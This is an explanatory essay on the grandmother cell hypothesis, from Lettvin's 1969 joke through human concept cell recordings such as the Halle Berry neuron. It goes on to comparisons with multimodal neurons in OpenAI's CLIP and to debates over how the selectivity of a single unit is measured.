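# Grandmother cells and the "Halle Berry neuron" in debates about interpreting neural networks

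## The grandmother cell: where the term came from and what it claims

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to one specific person or thing, such as your grandmother, and represents that person or thing by itself. If brains had such cells, someone recording from the right one could tell from its firing alone that you were looking at your grandmother. Most researchers instead think that recognition depends on a pattern of activity over many neurons, each of which helps to represent many different things, as Bowers, Martin and Gale report in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

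The term "grandmother cell" began as a classroom joke around 1969. People took it more seriously after 2005, when researchers found single neurons in human patients that fired in response to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. People who study artificial neural networks have since used the term to debate whether a single unit can have a meaning of its own.

### Lettvin's joke

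Jerome Lettvin trained as a psychiatrist and became a neurophysiologist at MIT. He is best known for showing that cells in a frog's eye respond to particular features, such as edges and moving objects. He also liked hoaxes. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Lettvin (1998) describes making up a mathematical theory of mood disorders with a friend over a bottle of wine, only to embarrass a colleague, and then learning that a journal editor wanted to print it.

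The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story Lettvin told in his lectures on perception. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) reprints it in abridged form from a letter that Lettvin sent to the vision scientist Horace Barlow in 1995. In the story, Akakhi Akakhievitch, a neurosurgeon in the Urals, believes that specific cells contain ideas, and he looks for the ones that contain "mother". He finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she is alive or stuffed, upside down, in a photograph or in a caricature. Portnoy, the mother-obsessed narrator of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, comes to his office, and Akakhievitch operates on him and destroys all of these cells. In the recovery room, Portnoy remembers his father, a red dress that walked around the house, and the blintzes on Thursday nights. When the surgeon asks who wore the dress or cooked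 the blintzes, Portnoy looks blank. He still knows what a mother is but can't remember his own. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells.

Lettvin's original joke involved about 18,000 cells, and the surgeon had to remove all of them. Much of the later criticism addresses a different theory, in which each grandmother has only one cell.

Lettvin almost certainly made up the story around 1969, although the abstract of Gross's article gives 1967. The body of the same article gives "around 1969", citing Barlow, and Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* also gives 1969. Roth's novel came out that year, and according to Discover (2009) it had only just appeared when Lettvin made up the story. The 1967 date also fits poorly with the abstract's own statement that the story came a few years after a proposal by Jerzy Konorski, whose book appeared in 1967.

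### Konorski's serious version

In *Integrative Activity of the Brain*, the Polish neurophysiologist Konorski predicted that single neurons would represent faces, hands, emotional expressions, places and other complex things. Lettvin did not know of the book. Konorski called these neurons "gnostic", from the Greek for knowledge, and he expected them to sit together in "gnostic fields", areas of the cortex that each handle one class of things.

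Gross traces Konorski's proposal to several kinds of evidence. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that cells further along the visual pathway respond to more specific shapes while tolerating more variation in where the shape appears, and Konorski supposed that this progression continues up to faces. Other researchers had shown that monkeys become bad at telling objects apart after surgery on the inferior temporal cortex, low on the side of the brain. Konorski also knew about the agnosias, in which brain-damaged people can see but fail to recognise what they see, from treating head wounds in a hospital near the front during the Second World War. Some patients lose the ability to recognise faces in particular. Konorski connected that deficit with the monkey results, placed a field for faces in the lower temporal lobe, and predicted that destroying a field would abolish recognition of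 its whole class.

The clinical evidence supports the fields better than it supports the neurons. A patient who can no longer recognise faces has lost many cells and the ability to recognise a whole class of things, which would also happen if each face were represented by a pattern of activity across the damaged region. Gross's own laboratory soon found cells in monkey inferior temporal cortex that fired selectively to hands or to faces, and Konorski took them as confirmation. But Gross reports that even the most selective face cells usually also respond, more weakly, to a variety of other faces.

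Meanwhile the joke was spreading faster than the book. By 1972 Barlow could criticise grandmother cells in print without defining them, and a year later another vision researcher, Colin Blakemore, wrote of a "great debate" on the question. The term then settled into introductory textbooks, where, Gross finds, it often serves as a straw man before the author presents the pattern view. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, attributes the term's persistence partly to a shortage of credible alternatives, and points out that few people knew the Portnoy story before the mid-1990s. Barwich also complains that writers switched between a cell for *my* grandmother and a cell for *any* grandmother. The parable is ambiguous in the same way, since Akakhievitch's cells respond to "a mother", yet Portnoy loses only the concept of his own mother when they are removed.

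### Three claims in one phrase

Definitions still vary, and *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) lists several. Gross requires a cell to respond to only one percept or concept. Barlow stresses that the response should survive changes in the thing's appearance. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers requires a unit that codes for one familiar thing and whose output an observer can interpret without looking at other units.

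Three claims about a grandmother cell should be kept separate. The selectivity claim is that the neuron responds to only one concept. The exclusiveness claim is that only this neuron represents the concept. The necessity claim is that removing the neuron removes the ability to recognise the concept. If a cell fires strongly when you see your grandmother and faintly when you see her house, the selectivity claim is false of that cell, but the other two could still be true.

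The cell responds to the house, so it fails a strict test of selectivity. Bowers, who counts himself among "a few oddballs" still defending the theory, would probably call it a grandmother cell anyway. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he requires only that a neuron respond most strongly to one familiar thing. It may respond less strongly to similar things, and recognition occurs when its firing passes a threshold. If the cell fires 40 times a second for your grandmother and 5 times for the house (invented numbers), a threshold of 20 distinguishes the two.

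The distinction between what a unit responds to and what it codes for is clear in a model whose wiring is known. James McClelland and David Rumelhart's 1981 computer model of reading has one unit for each word. The word "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue", but that unit still codes for "blue" because the designers wired it that way. No one has such a wiring diagram for a person. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, object that Bowers relies on this distinction without ever defining "codes for". Their objection seems fair, because without an independent test of what a cell codes for, a defender can dismiss any response that doesn't fit. A response to your grandmother's house is especially awkward for the defender, since the house is connected with her but doesn't look like her.

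Recording from one cell cannot establish exclusiveness, because it cannot show that no other cell does the same job. Lettvin's story has thousands of cells for one mother, and Gross's definition also permits many grandmother cells with identical responses, so you could lose one or two and still recognize your grandmother.

Showing that a cell is necessary for recognising someone requires silencing it and testing whether the person is still recognised. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, describe an imaginary machine that examines customers and serves each one pie, salad, noodles or steak. A lamp turns red for pie, green for salad and so on. It always matches the decision but plays no part in making it. Thomas and French suspect that grandmother cells, like the lamp, reflect recognition without helping to produce it.

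Their main evidence comes from 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, recorded while monkeys sorted pictures of trees from pictures of other things. Given the recordings, a program could identify which kind of picture a monkey had seen with 83% accuracy. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded to only one of the two categories made no significant difference, but leaving out 49 others, which responded to both categories but more strongly to one, made the program much less accurate. The result is suggestive, but the researchers removed the cells only from the analysis, so it shows what information the remaining recordings held, not which cells the monkeys used. Also, none of the 57 responded to every picture in the category it responded to, so none was a grandmother cell for trees.

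The version that people actually defend is weaker and combines Lettvin's duplicates with Bowers's threshold. It abandons exclusiveness and relaxes selectivity, and necessity, if it applies at all, applies to the whole set of duplicates. The remaining claim is that an observer can tell what a single cell stands for by looking at its output. The cell that fires faintly to the house meets this standard, provided the observer knows the threshold.

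### Localist, sparse and distributed codes

In a localist code, you can read each unit on its own as standing for one thing. In a distributed code, a pattern over many units represents a thing, and you cannot read any of the units alone. Discover compares this to a football crowd making pictures out of coloured squares, where one spectator may hold up the same colour for several pictures. In a sparse code, each thing activates only a small share of the units.

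Ten units, each either on or off, illustrate the trade-off. If each thing has its own unit, the ten units can represent 10 things. If each thing switches on a different combination of three units, they can represent (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120 things. If any pattern can stand for a thing, they can represent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 things.

Codes that can represent more things are harder to read from a single unit. Suppose you can see only that unit 4 is on. In the first code, only one candidate remains. In the second, unit 4 is in 36 of the 120 combinations, so 36 candidates remain. In the third, 512 remain.

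Overlapping patterns are even harder to read when several things are present at once. Suppose that in the three-unit code your grandmother is units 1, 2 and 3 and her dog is units 4, 5 and 6. When both are present, units 1 to 6 are active. But a thing with the pattern 1, 2, 4 and another with the pattern 3, 5, 6 would activate the same six units, and so would eight other pairs. The one-unit code avoids this ambiguity because two active units always mean two things. It also uses all 1,024 patterns, but to represent the possible combinations of its ten things. A version of this trade-off appears in language models under the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network uses overlapping directions to represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

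Plaut and McClelland also caution that a code is localist or distributed only relative to some set of things. The reading model's layer of letter units, for example, is localist for letters but distributed for words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter unit responds to many words.

Barwich and Roy also disagree about how sparse codes relate to grandmother cells. Barwich treats sparse coding as a rival to grandmother cells, in which small groups of neurons represent things and each neuron responds to more than one of them. Roy replies in a 2020 commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science* that nobody can assign a meaning to a single neuron in a population code, even a sparse one, so a neuron with a clear meaning cannot belong to such a code. The ten units suggest that this is too strong. A single unit can cut 120 candidates to 36, which is partial information,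 so legibility looks more like a matter of degree.

### The classical arguments against one cell per concept

The best-known argument against grandmother cells is that the brain has too few cells to use a one-cell code. The premise is that such a code needs a separate cell for everything a person can recognise. A person could learn to recognise any of the billions of people alive, and no brain can spare billions of cells for faces. Bowers quotes the neuroscientist Doris Tsao making roughly this argument in an interview. He replies that the premise misstates the theory, which concerns only *familiar* things, and nobody is familiar with six billion people. Thomas and French, defending Bowers, note that the theory also doesn't require a cell for your grandmother crying or for the sentence "Have a nice day".

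The reply succeeds, though duplicate cells reduce the number of things the brain could represent. Plaut and McClelland estimate that the medial temporal lobe, the brain region that includes the hippocampus and amygdala and is central to forming memories, has about a billion neurons. If each thing had 18,000 dedicated cells, as in Lettvin's story, that region would have room for about 55,000 things. That may be plenty, but the limit can no longer be ignored.

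A second argument against grandmother cells is that neurons die. If a single cell stood for your grandmother, its death would erase your knowledge of her and leave your knowledge of everyone else intact. People do not seem to lose their knowledge of relatives one at a time, so, the argument goes, no single cell can stand for a person. This objection fails if several duplicate cells stand for her, but Thomas and French extend it. The brain tends to keep cells with similar preferences close together, so the duplicates ought to be neighbours, and a small patch of damage, for instance in early Alzheimer's disease, should occasionally destroy them all. They know of no patient who lost knowledge of just one familiar person or object. In a review of 79 case studies that they cite, most patients had lost knowledge of broad classes of living things.

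*Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* includes the necessity claim in its definition of a grandmother cell and cites, as counter-evidence, people with strokes or dementia who fail to recognise close family. This is quite different from failing to recognise one person while still recognising everyone else. The absence of patients with such a selective loss is evidence against grandmother cells that are irreplaceable and clustered together. It is much weaker evidence against duplicate cells scattered among cells for other people, because any injury large enough to destroy all the duplicates would also destroy their neighbours.

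Plaut and McClelland's argument from new objects goes deeper. People recognise things they have never met before, such as a passing car, a tulip in a vase or a particular piece of toast. No cell can already be dedicated to an object the person has never encountered, so recognising that piece of toast must depend on experience with other pieces of toast.

Bowers agrees, but denies that this is a problem. He argues that a cell for tulips in general can pass its threshold for a new tulip, and that a particular tulip needs its own cell only if McClelland can tell it from the others. Each tulip's particular look might come from the set of cells active across all levels of the visual system. Plaut and McClelland had anticipated the proposal of cells for whole classes and thought it unstable. Toast, for example, varies in bread, browning and topping. They argued that wherever the theorist stops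 adding cells, a single cell will cover slices that differ in some way that matters in some context. If the theorist instead gives every remembered slice its own cell and lets all of them contribute to recognising the next one, recognition depends on many cells together and the code is no longer localist.

Bowers's answer in effect accepts the other side's view that patterns across many cells represent the finer differences. The two sides therefore disagree less than the textbook contrast suggests. They still dispute whether the brain also has cells for familiar things that an observer could interpret one at a time.

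## The Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry neurons in the human brain

When drugs fail to control a person's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes deep in the brain for a week or so to find where the seizures start. Many of these electrodes end in the medial temporal lobe, and fine wires at their tips can record individual neurons firing. The patients are awake, so researchers can show them pictures of people and places they know and see which cells respond.

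In earlier recordings, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues had noticed a cell that responded only to three very different pictures of Bill Clinton and another, in a different patient, that responded only to the Beatles. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), they searched for such cells systematically in eight patients.

### The 2005 experiment

The search began with a screening session in which a patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers chose some of the pictures after interviewing the patient. Soon afterwards, they ran a testing session with about 89 pictures, including three to eight different ones of each person or thing that had made a cell respond, plus some unrelated ones. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time. Patients pressed a key to report whether it showed a human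 face, which kept them looking but didn't require them to recognise anyone.

The published results come from 21 testing sessions, in which the researchers recorded 993 units. Of these, 343 were single neurons and 650 were "multi-units", signals from several neurons that the software could not separate. The researchers counted a unit as responding to a picture if, between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, it produced at least two spikes (electrical pulses from a neuron) and its firing exceeded its baseline average by more than five standard deviations. Only 132 units responded to any picture, and on average these responded to 2.8% of the pictures.

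A cell that fires to one photograph of an actress might be responding to her hair or to the background. The researchers therefore tested for invariance, meaning that a cell prefers one person or thing across very different pictures of it. For a possible Jennifer Aniston cell, they compared the seven pictures of Aniston with all the other pictures. At each cutoff number of spikes, they calculated the hit rate, which is the share of Aniston pictures above the cutoff, and the false positive rate, which is the share of other pictures above it. Plotting one rate against the other as the cutoff is lowered gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen Aniston picture evoked more firing than a randomly chosen other picture, so 0.5 means no preference and 1 means that every Aniston picture evoked more firing than every non-Aniston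 picture. The researchers repeated the calculation with 99 random sets of seven pictures, and a cell passed only if its real area was larger than all 99.

Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed the test: 38 for people, 6 for landmarks, 5 for animals and 2 for foods. Their areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94. At 0.76, an unrelated picture would still draw a stronger response than a picture of the preferred subject about a quarter of the time, so passing the test shows that a unit reliably responds more to one subject, not that it responds only to that subject.

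The Aniston cell, in the left hippocampus of one patient, had an area under the ROC curve of 1.00. It was almost silent at baseline and fired about five spikes in response to a typical picture of her alone. It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. The researchers counted those pictures as non-targets, so the perfect score applies only to pictures of Aniston alone. It would probably have been lower if they had counted every picture of her as a target.

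The Halle Berry cell, in another patient's right hippocampus, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. It responded to photographs of Berry, a drawing of her, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played, but not to other images of Catwoman. It also responded to the written words "Halle Berry". A face and a string of letters share no visual features, so the cell must have been responding to something more abstract than appearance. Eight of the 132 responsive units fired to a person or object and to its written name, but to no other name.

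A third example shows that a response can depend on what the patient believes. One multi-unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to its written name, and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House.

### Why the discoverers rejected the label

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think they had found grandmother cells, because some units responded to more than one individual or object. They also noted that the sessions were so short that they could test only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise, yet they still found pictures that activated the cells. This suggests that each cell responds to more than one kind of thing.

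Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two individuals or objects, but only two of the eight were single neurons. The other six were multi-units, which are mixtures of neurons and can respond to two people because they contain a cell for each. The speed with which the researchers found their cells is a much stronger argument against the selectivity claim, and it can be quantified.

An average session covered about 47 units and 94 screening pictures, or about 4,400 unit-picture pairs. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) assume that the region has about a billion neurons. If each concept had exactly one cell there, each pair would have a one-in-a-billion chance of being a match. The chance of finding even one match would be about 4 in a million per session and about 1 in 11,000 over all 21 sessions, but the recordings yielded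 132 responsive units.

This calculation rules out the exclusiveness claim, but few people defend that claim. Suppose instead that each cell stands for only one thing but has many duplicates, as in Lettvin's joke. The total number of neurons then no longer affects the result, because a recorded cell is a match whenever its one thing is among the 94 pictures. If a person recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, the range that Waydo and colleagues use, the chance of a match is between 0.3% and 0.9% per cell, and the 21 sessions should have produced between 3 and 9 matches. That is still far short of 132, but the gap is a factor of 14 to 43, compared with more than a million under the exclusiveness claim. A defender could shrink the gap further by supposing that film stars and other very familiar things have more duplicates than a type of spoon does.

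Waydo and colleagues estimated how many things a cell responds to. They defined sparseness as the probability that a neuron responds to a randomly chosen thing. For a strict grandmother cell, this is one divided by the number of things the person can recognise. They first treated every possible value as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to update on the responses in each of 34 sessions, and averaged the results. With the same five-standard-deviation threshold, the average estimate was 0.54% and the most likely value was 0.23%. At these rates, between 2 and 5 million out of a billion neurons would respond to a typical thing. At 0.54%, each cell would respond to between 50 and 150 of the things a person knows.

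These figures are rough. Loosening the threshold to three standard deviations more than doubles the average estimate, to 1.2%. The model also assumes that all cells are equally sparse. It predicted that about 16 units would respond in a typical session, but about 8 did, which suggests that responses are concentrated in fewer cells than the model allows. Waydo and colleagues regard the estimate as an upper bound because electrodes miss silent neurons and the patients saw mostly familiar things. In 2009, Discover reported a later, lower estimate of about a million cells per picture and a few dozen pictures per cell.

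Waydo and colleagues also leave open the possibility that each cell responds to only one thing. The cells might represent only things that the patient has encountered recently, which could number in the hundreds. If there were 185 such things, a cell that responds to 0.54% of them would respond to just one. Even then, millions of cells would respond to each thing.

Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, accepted that cells this selective and abstract could in principle be grandmother cells, but argued that this extreme interpretation is unlikely. In their view, the code is sparse, and each cell helps represent several things.

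### What the two sides disagree about

Bowers drew nearly the opposite conclusion in his 2009 article *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, arguing that localist models fit single-cell recordings better than distributed ones. He defends only the relaxed form of selectivity and gives up exclusiveness, so the sampling argument against a single cell per concept doesn't count against his position. The estimate that each cell responds to 50 to 150 things does, if the brain uses all of those responses.

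Roy cites a cell from later recordings that fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and less strongly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Bowers can treat it as a Winfrey cell whose response to Goldberg falls below the threshold for recognition. Plaut and McClelland, in their 2010 reply, hold that the relation between neurons and things is many-to-many, so they reject both selectivity and exclusiveness. On their view, the weaker response is part of how the brain represents Goldberg. The recording fits both views, because an electrode records when a cell fires but not what other cells do with its output.

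In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) also replied to Bowers. They argued that localist and distributed codes lie on one continuum, so researchers would do better to measure how sparse a code is than to sort codes into types. This seems sensible advice for experimenters, but it leaves Bowers's question unanswered, because two equally sparse codes could differ in whether the brain uses a cell's weaker responses.

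Roy goes further than Bowers in defending selectivity by allowing a cell's one concept to be as broad as "animals" or "houses". Cells that respond to a whole category then count as grandmother cells, and there is plenty of evidence for those, but such cells don't identify a particular person, such as one's grandmother. Roy also cites an estimate from the 2008 paper that 40% of medial temporal lobe cells have this kind of explicit tuning. In the 2005 data, invariant units made up 39% of the units that responded, but only 5% of all the units recorded.

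### Whether the brain needs these cells

The necessity claim has the least support. Roy describes a 2010 experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues that comes closest to giving the cells a functional role. In each patient, the researchers found four neurons that each responded most strongly to a different image. They then superimposed two of the images and asked the patient to think about one. Every tenth of a second, a computer adjusted how visible each image was according to which neurons were firing more. Patients made the target image fully visible in 596 of 864 trials.

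The result shows that thinking of someone is enough to make the cell fire, even when the screen does not show that person alone, and that an outside observer can use the cell's output. But the researchers built the connection from the cells to the screen, so it remains open whether the patient's brain uses that output to recognise anyone.

Thomas and French accept that some cells respond selectively to one person, and dispute only that these cells are necessary for recognising that person. They consider three ways the brain might wire them. "Dead-end" cells receive signals from the neurons that recognise your grandmother but pass nothing on to the neurons that make you say hello to her. "Bottleneck" cells are almost the only route to those neurons, so losing them would stop you recognising her but not other people. "Integrated" cells are one route among many, so losing them would make little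 difference. Thomas and French think the integrated arrangement is most likely and know of no evidence for bottlenecks.

The case of a patient known as H.M. is better evidence against bottlenecks in the medial temporal lobe than the monkey recordings that Thomas and French rely on. Surgeons removed most of this region from both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) report in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* that he could no longer form new memories but performed about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. If a person can lose most of the region and still recognise things, no cell in it can be necessary for recognition in general.

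The timing of the responses also suggests that these cells do something other than visual recognition. The responses begin about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, which is late for visual processing. This makes it harder to use the Halle Berry neuron as evidence for Bowers's theory, because Bowers and colleagues describe grandmother cells as part of the visual system, where they identify objects and faces. Even if the cells reported in 2005 were perfectly selective, they might still not be the kind of cell the theory describes.

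### From grandmother cells to concept cells

Quian Quiroga calls these neurons "concept cells" and argues that they play a role in memory. Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue that a group of concept cells represents each person, place or thing, and that the groups for two things overlap if someone has learned to connect them. If you meet a stranger alongside a friend, some of the cells that fire for your friend may start firing for the stranger too. The cells provide a rough outline of the event and link it to the sights and sounds stored in other parts of the brain.

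Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that fired to photographs of the actor Mr. T, to his written name, and to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. They think the pattern reflects one patient's experience rather than a general category of *Rocky* characters. On their account, the response to Lundgren is useful because it records an association, whereas Bowers has to treat it as something the threshold filters out.

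A study of sleeping patients, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, fits the memory account. Researchers recorded 1,415 neurons in patients who had learned a story. Neurons that responded to the people and things in the story fired again during deep sleep, close enough together in time to strengthen the connections between them. But they did not fire in the order of the story, so any record of the sequence must come from elsewhere.

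Other researchers doubt that the cells are as conceptual as this implies. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 12 patients ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. Of the 1,577 neurons active enough to analyse, 155 distinguished between celebrities, and 102 of these responded to more than one. The team used an artificial network trained on faces to make a map on which similar-looking faces lie close together. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the celebrities a neuron responded to fell within a single region of the map, so these cells seem to respond to a type of face.

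Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the patients saw each photograph only once and that the threshold for a response was two standard deviations, not five. False positives are a serious worry because the first of the two statistical tests lets through 5% of neurons by chance, which would be about 79 out of 1,577, although the second test would remove some of them. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also suggest that celebrities who look alike may be connected in the patients' minds. Cao and colleagues tried to separate looks from association, using ratings of how closely people associate pairs of celebrities. Of the 62 neurons in that comparison, 16 followed only looks, 6 only association, 21 both and 19 neither. The 16 neurons that followed only looks are some evidence that looks matter on their own, although the 21 that followed both cannot settle the question.

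A looser threshold will also generally make cells look less selective. Two thirds of the identity neurons in this study responded to several people, compared with eight of the 51 invariant units in 2005, but the two teams used different tests on different pictures, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### Does a cell's meaning change with context?

For an observer to interpret a single cell, the cell should mean the same thing on different occasions. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this by teaching nine patients short stories, two about each of two people or places. In one story, the patient meets Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Of 737 units, 33 responded preferentially to one of the people or places, and only one of the 33 fired differently between the two stories about that person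 or place. When patients later retold the stories from memory, none of the 22 units that could still be analysed fired differently between the two stories. A program using all the recorded cells identified the person or place in a story 84% of the time, but identified which of the two stories it was only 46% of the time, no better than guessing.

This is encouraging for anyone hoping to interpret single cells, and surprising, because cells in the hippocampus of rats and monkeys often change their responses when the setting changes.

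Recordings of people listening to speech suggest instead that meaning is spread across many neurons. In October 2026, Vladimir Gubailovsky reported in the Russian magazine TechInsider on a study in *Nature Neuroscience* in which ten patients listened to recorded stories. Firing in the hippocampus reflected what the words meant, even after the researchers had allowed for their sounds and grammar. Each word evoked a pattern across the whole group of recorded neurons, and no single cell carried its meaning.

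Yan and Hayden (2026), in *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, describe a similar experiment in more detail. Fifteen patients listened to 47 minutes of podcasts while the team recorded 498 neurons. Individual neurons responded to many words with unrelated meanings, and for many neurons the preferred nouns were further apart in meaning than randomly chosen nouns. The team also simulated a population of concept cells with the sparseness that Waydo and colleagues estimated, and found that the real neurons responded far more broadly. In all 15 patients, the words that a neuron preferred shifted from one story to another. Yan and Hayden call the neurons "polysemantic", a term from research on artificial networks.

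Two features of the podcast study call for caution about how selective these neurons are. The podcasts contained 7,346 words, or one every 0.38 seconds, and many responses in the 2005 study lasted longer than that. A slow response to one word could therefore look like a response to the unrelated words that followed. Yan and Hayden also inferred part of each neuron's tuning from a statistical model that predicted responses to 50,000 nouns, most of which the patients never heard. However, they checked that a model favouring sparse tuning gave the same results.

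Two related studies strengthen the case that context matters. Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, found that the response to a word reflects the words before it. Baylor College of Medicine reported on a study of bilingual people in which the relations between meanings were similar in both languages, but the neurons used for each were not identical. A cell that stood for a concept regardless of how it was presented should respond to the word in either language. Hayden co-wrote both studies and the podcast work, so these are not three independent confirmations.

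The results of Rey and colleagues and those of Yan and Hayden may conflict less than they seem to. Rey and colleagues used two people or places per session, chosen because some cell already responded to them, so they could not have noticed if the same cells also responded to unrelated words such as "ladder" or "Tuesday". Yan and Hayden played thousands of ordinary words and may have missed the few names to which a concept cell would respond strongly. They do not reject concept cells, and suggest that showing isolated pictures of famous people favours dedicated neurons while continuous speech favours overlapping ones. This explanation is plausible, and it predicts that the same cell would look selective in the picture task and polysemantic in the speech task. Recording the same neurons in both tasks would test it.

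## OpenAI's 2021 comparison with neurons in an image model

CLIP is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions and announced in January 2021. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. CLIP scores a pair by treating the two lists as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when the arrows point the same way. Training raised each picture's score with its own caption and lowered its scores with others. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports a training set of 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To classify a photograph, a user writes candidate captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the one with the highest score.

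In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, published in the online journal Distill in March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues reported that some neurons on CLIP's image side respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of written words. The article's author notes credit Nick Cammarata with connecting these multimodal neurons to the ones recorded in people, and that connection became the frame for the whole article.

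### The Spider-Man neuron

Near the start of their paper, Goh and colleagues compare the Halle Berry cell with a CLIP neuron and a neuron from Inception v1, an older image model.

| What the neuron responds to | Halle Berry cell | CLIP, unit 244 | Inception v1, unit 483 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Berry, in and out of costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | Faces in general |
| Drawings | Sketches of Berry | Spider-Man comics and spider icons | No significant response |
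| Images of text | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and some other words | No significant response |

The Berry cell and unit 244 are less alike than the layout suggests. The cell responded to one woman and her name, whereas the unit responds to a broader theme that includes Spider-Man, spiders and the word "spider".

The face detector is also an odd control because it differs from unit 244 in two ways: its network never saw captions, and it detects faces in general rather than a particular person. A fairer control would be a neuron that responds to one person in a network trained only on pictures. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* describes such units in a face network, along with others that respond to several identities. Goh and colleagues expected such neurons to exist, but thought CLIP's person neurons were unusual because they also respond to drawings, names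 and associated things.

To work out what a neuron responds to, the team ran many images through the network and looked at the ones that activated the neuron most. They also used feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise the neuron's activation, and they turned English words into pictures to check which words activated it. They judged 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, where each neuron applies one learned filter across the whole picture. They called 38 (76%) interpretable and 9 (18%) polysemantic with interpretable facets, and they could not make sense of the other 3 (6%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share runs from 64% to 88%.

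### Measuring how selective a neuron is

The neuron that OpenAI's researchers studied most closely responds to Donald Trump, the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees, and someone who could not see the activations sorted the images into categories. Over 90% of the images that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron responded less strongly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

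A very strong response almost always means the picture shows Trump, but the neuron can also fire for other pictures, because weaker responses are far more common than strong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large collection includes 1,000 pictures of Trump. Only 100 pictures in the collection produce responses above 30 standard deviations, and 95 of those show him. Another 10,000 produce responses between 5 and 30, and 500 of those show him. Then 95% of the responses above 30 are to pictures of Trump, but only 6% of all responses above 5 are. A cutoff of 30 would miss nine in ten pictures of him, and a cutoff of 5 would include 16 wrong pictures for every right one.

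That would be a problem for Bowers's version of the grandmother cell, which needs a threshold that separates the preferred thing from everything else. Goh and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that, because they sampled a fixed number of images at each level of activation, their plot shows precision (the share of responses at that level that are to Trump) but not recall (the share of Trump pictures that get such a response). They partly addressed this by measuring responses to photographs of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone. The responses to Trump were highest, but the team had hand-picked these photographs, which showed faces clearly.

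Bowers had already co-authored a paper showing how badly measures of selectivity can disagree. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) applied several of them to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. One unit looks like a detector for Monarch butterflies, which make up 59 of the 60 images that activate it most. But the data included 1,241 Monarch pictures, so a cutoff at the top 60 images misses 95% of them, including 72 that did not activate the unit at all. A lower cutoff catches more Monarchs but also many more images of other things. At the cutoff that best balances hits against false alarms, about 99% of the images above it show something other than a Monarch. Fewer than 2 in every 1,000 images were Monarchs, so even with a modest false-alarm rate, false alarms far outnumber them.

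Another common measure is (A − B) / (A + B), where A is the unit's average activation for Monarchs and B is its average for everything else. The butterfly unit scores 0.92 out of a possible 1. This high score can be misleading because the unit's activation is zero for more than 80% of all the images, which keeps B small even if many non-Monarch images activate it strongly.

Gale and colleagues found that none of the AlexNet units they examined passed the strictest test, in which every picture of the preferred class must activate the unit more than any picture of another class. Bowers and others had found units that pass an equivalent test in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, but only in networks trained to remember several words at once. Bowers attributes this to the ambiguity of overlapping patterns, which a separate unit for each word avoids. Gale and colleagues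 caution that the difference might instead come from the small size of those networks.

Looking only at a neuron's strongest responses can also give the wrong idea of what it usually responds to. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for a neuron that responds most to the word "Ghana". Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity.

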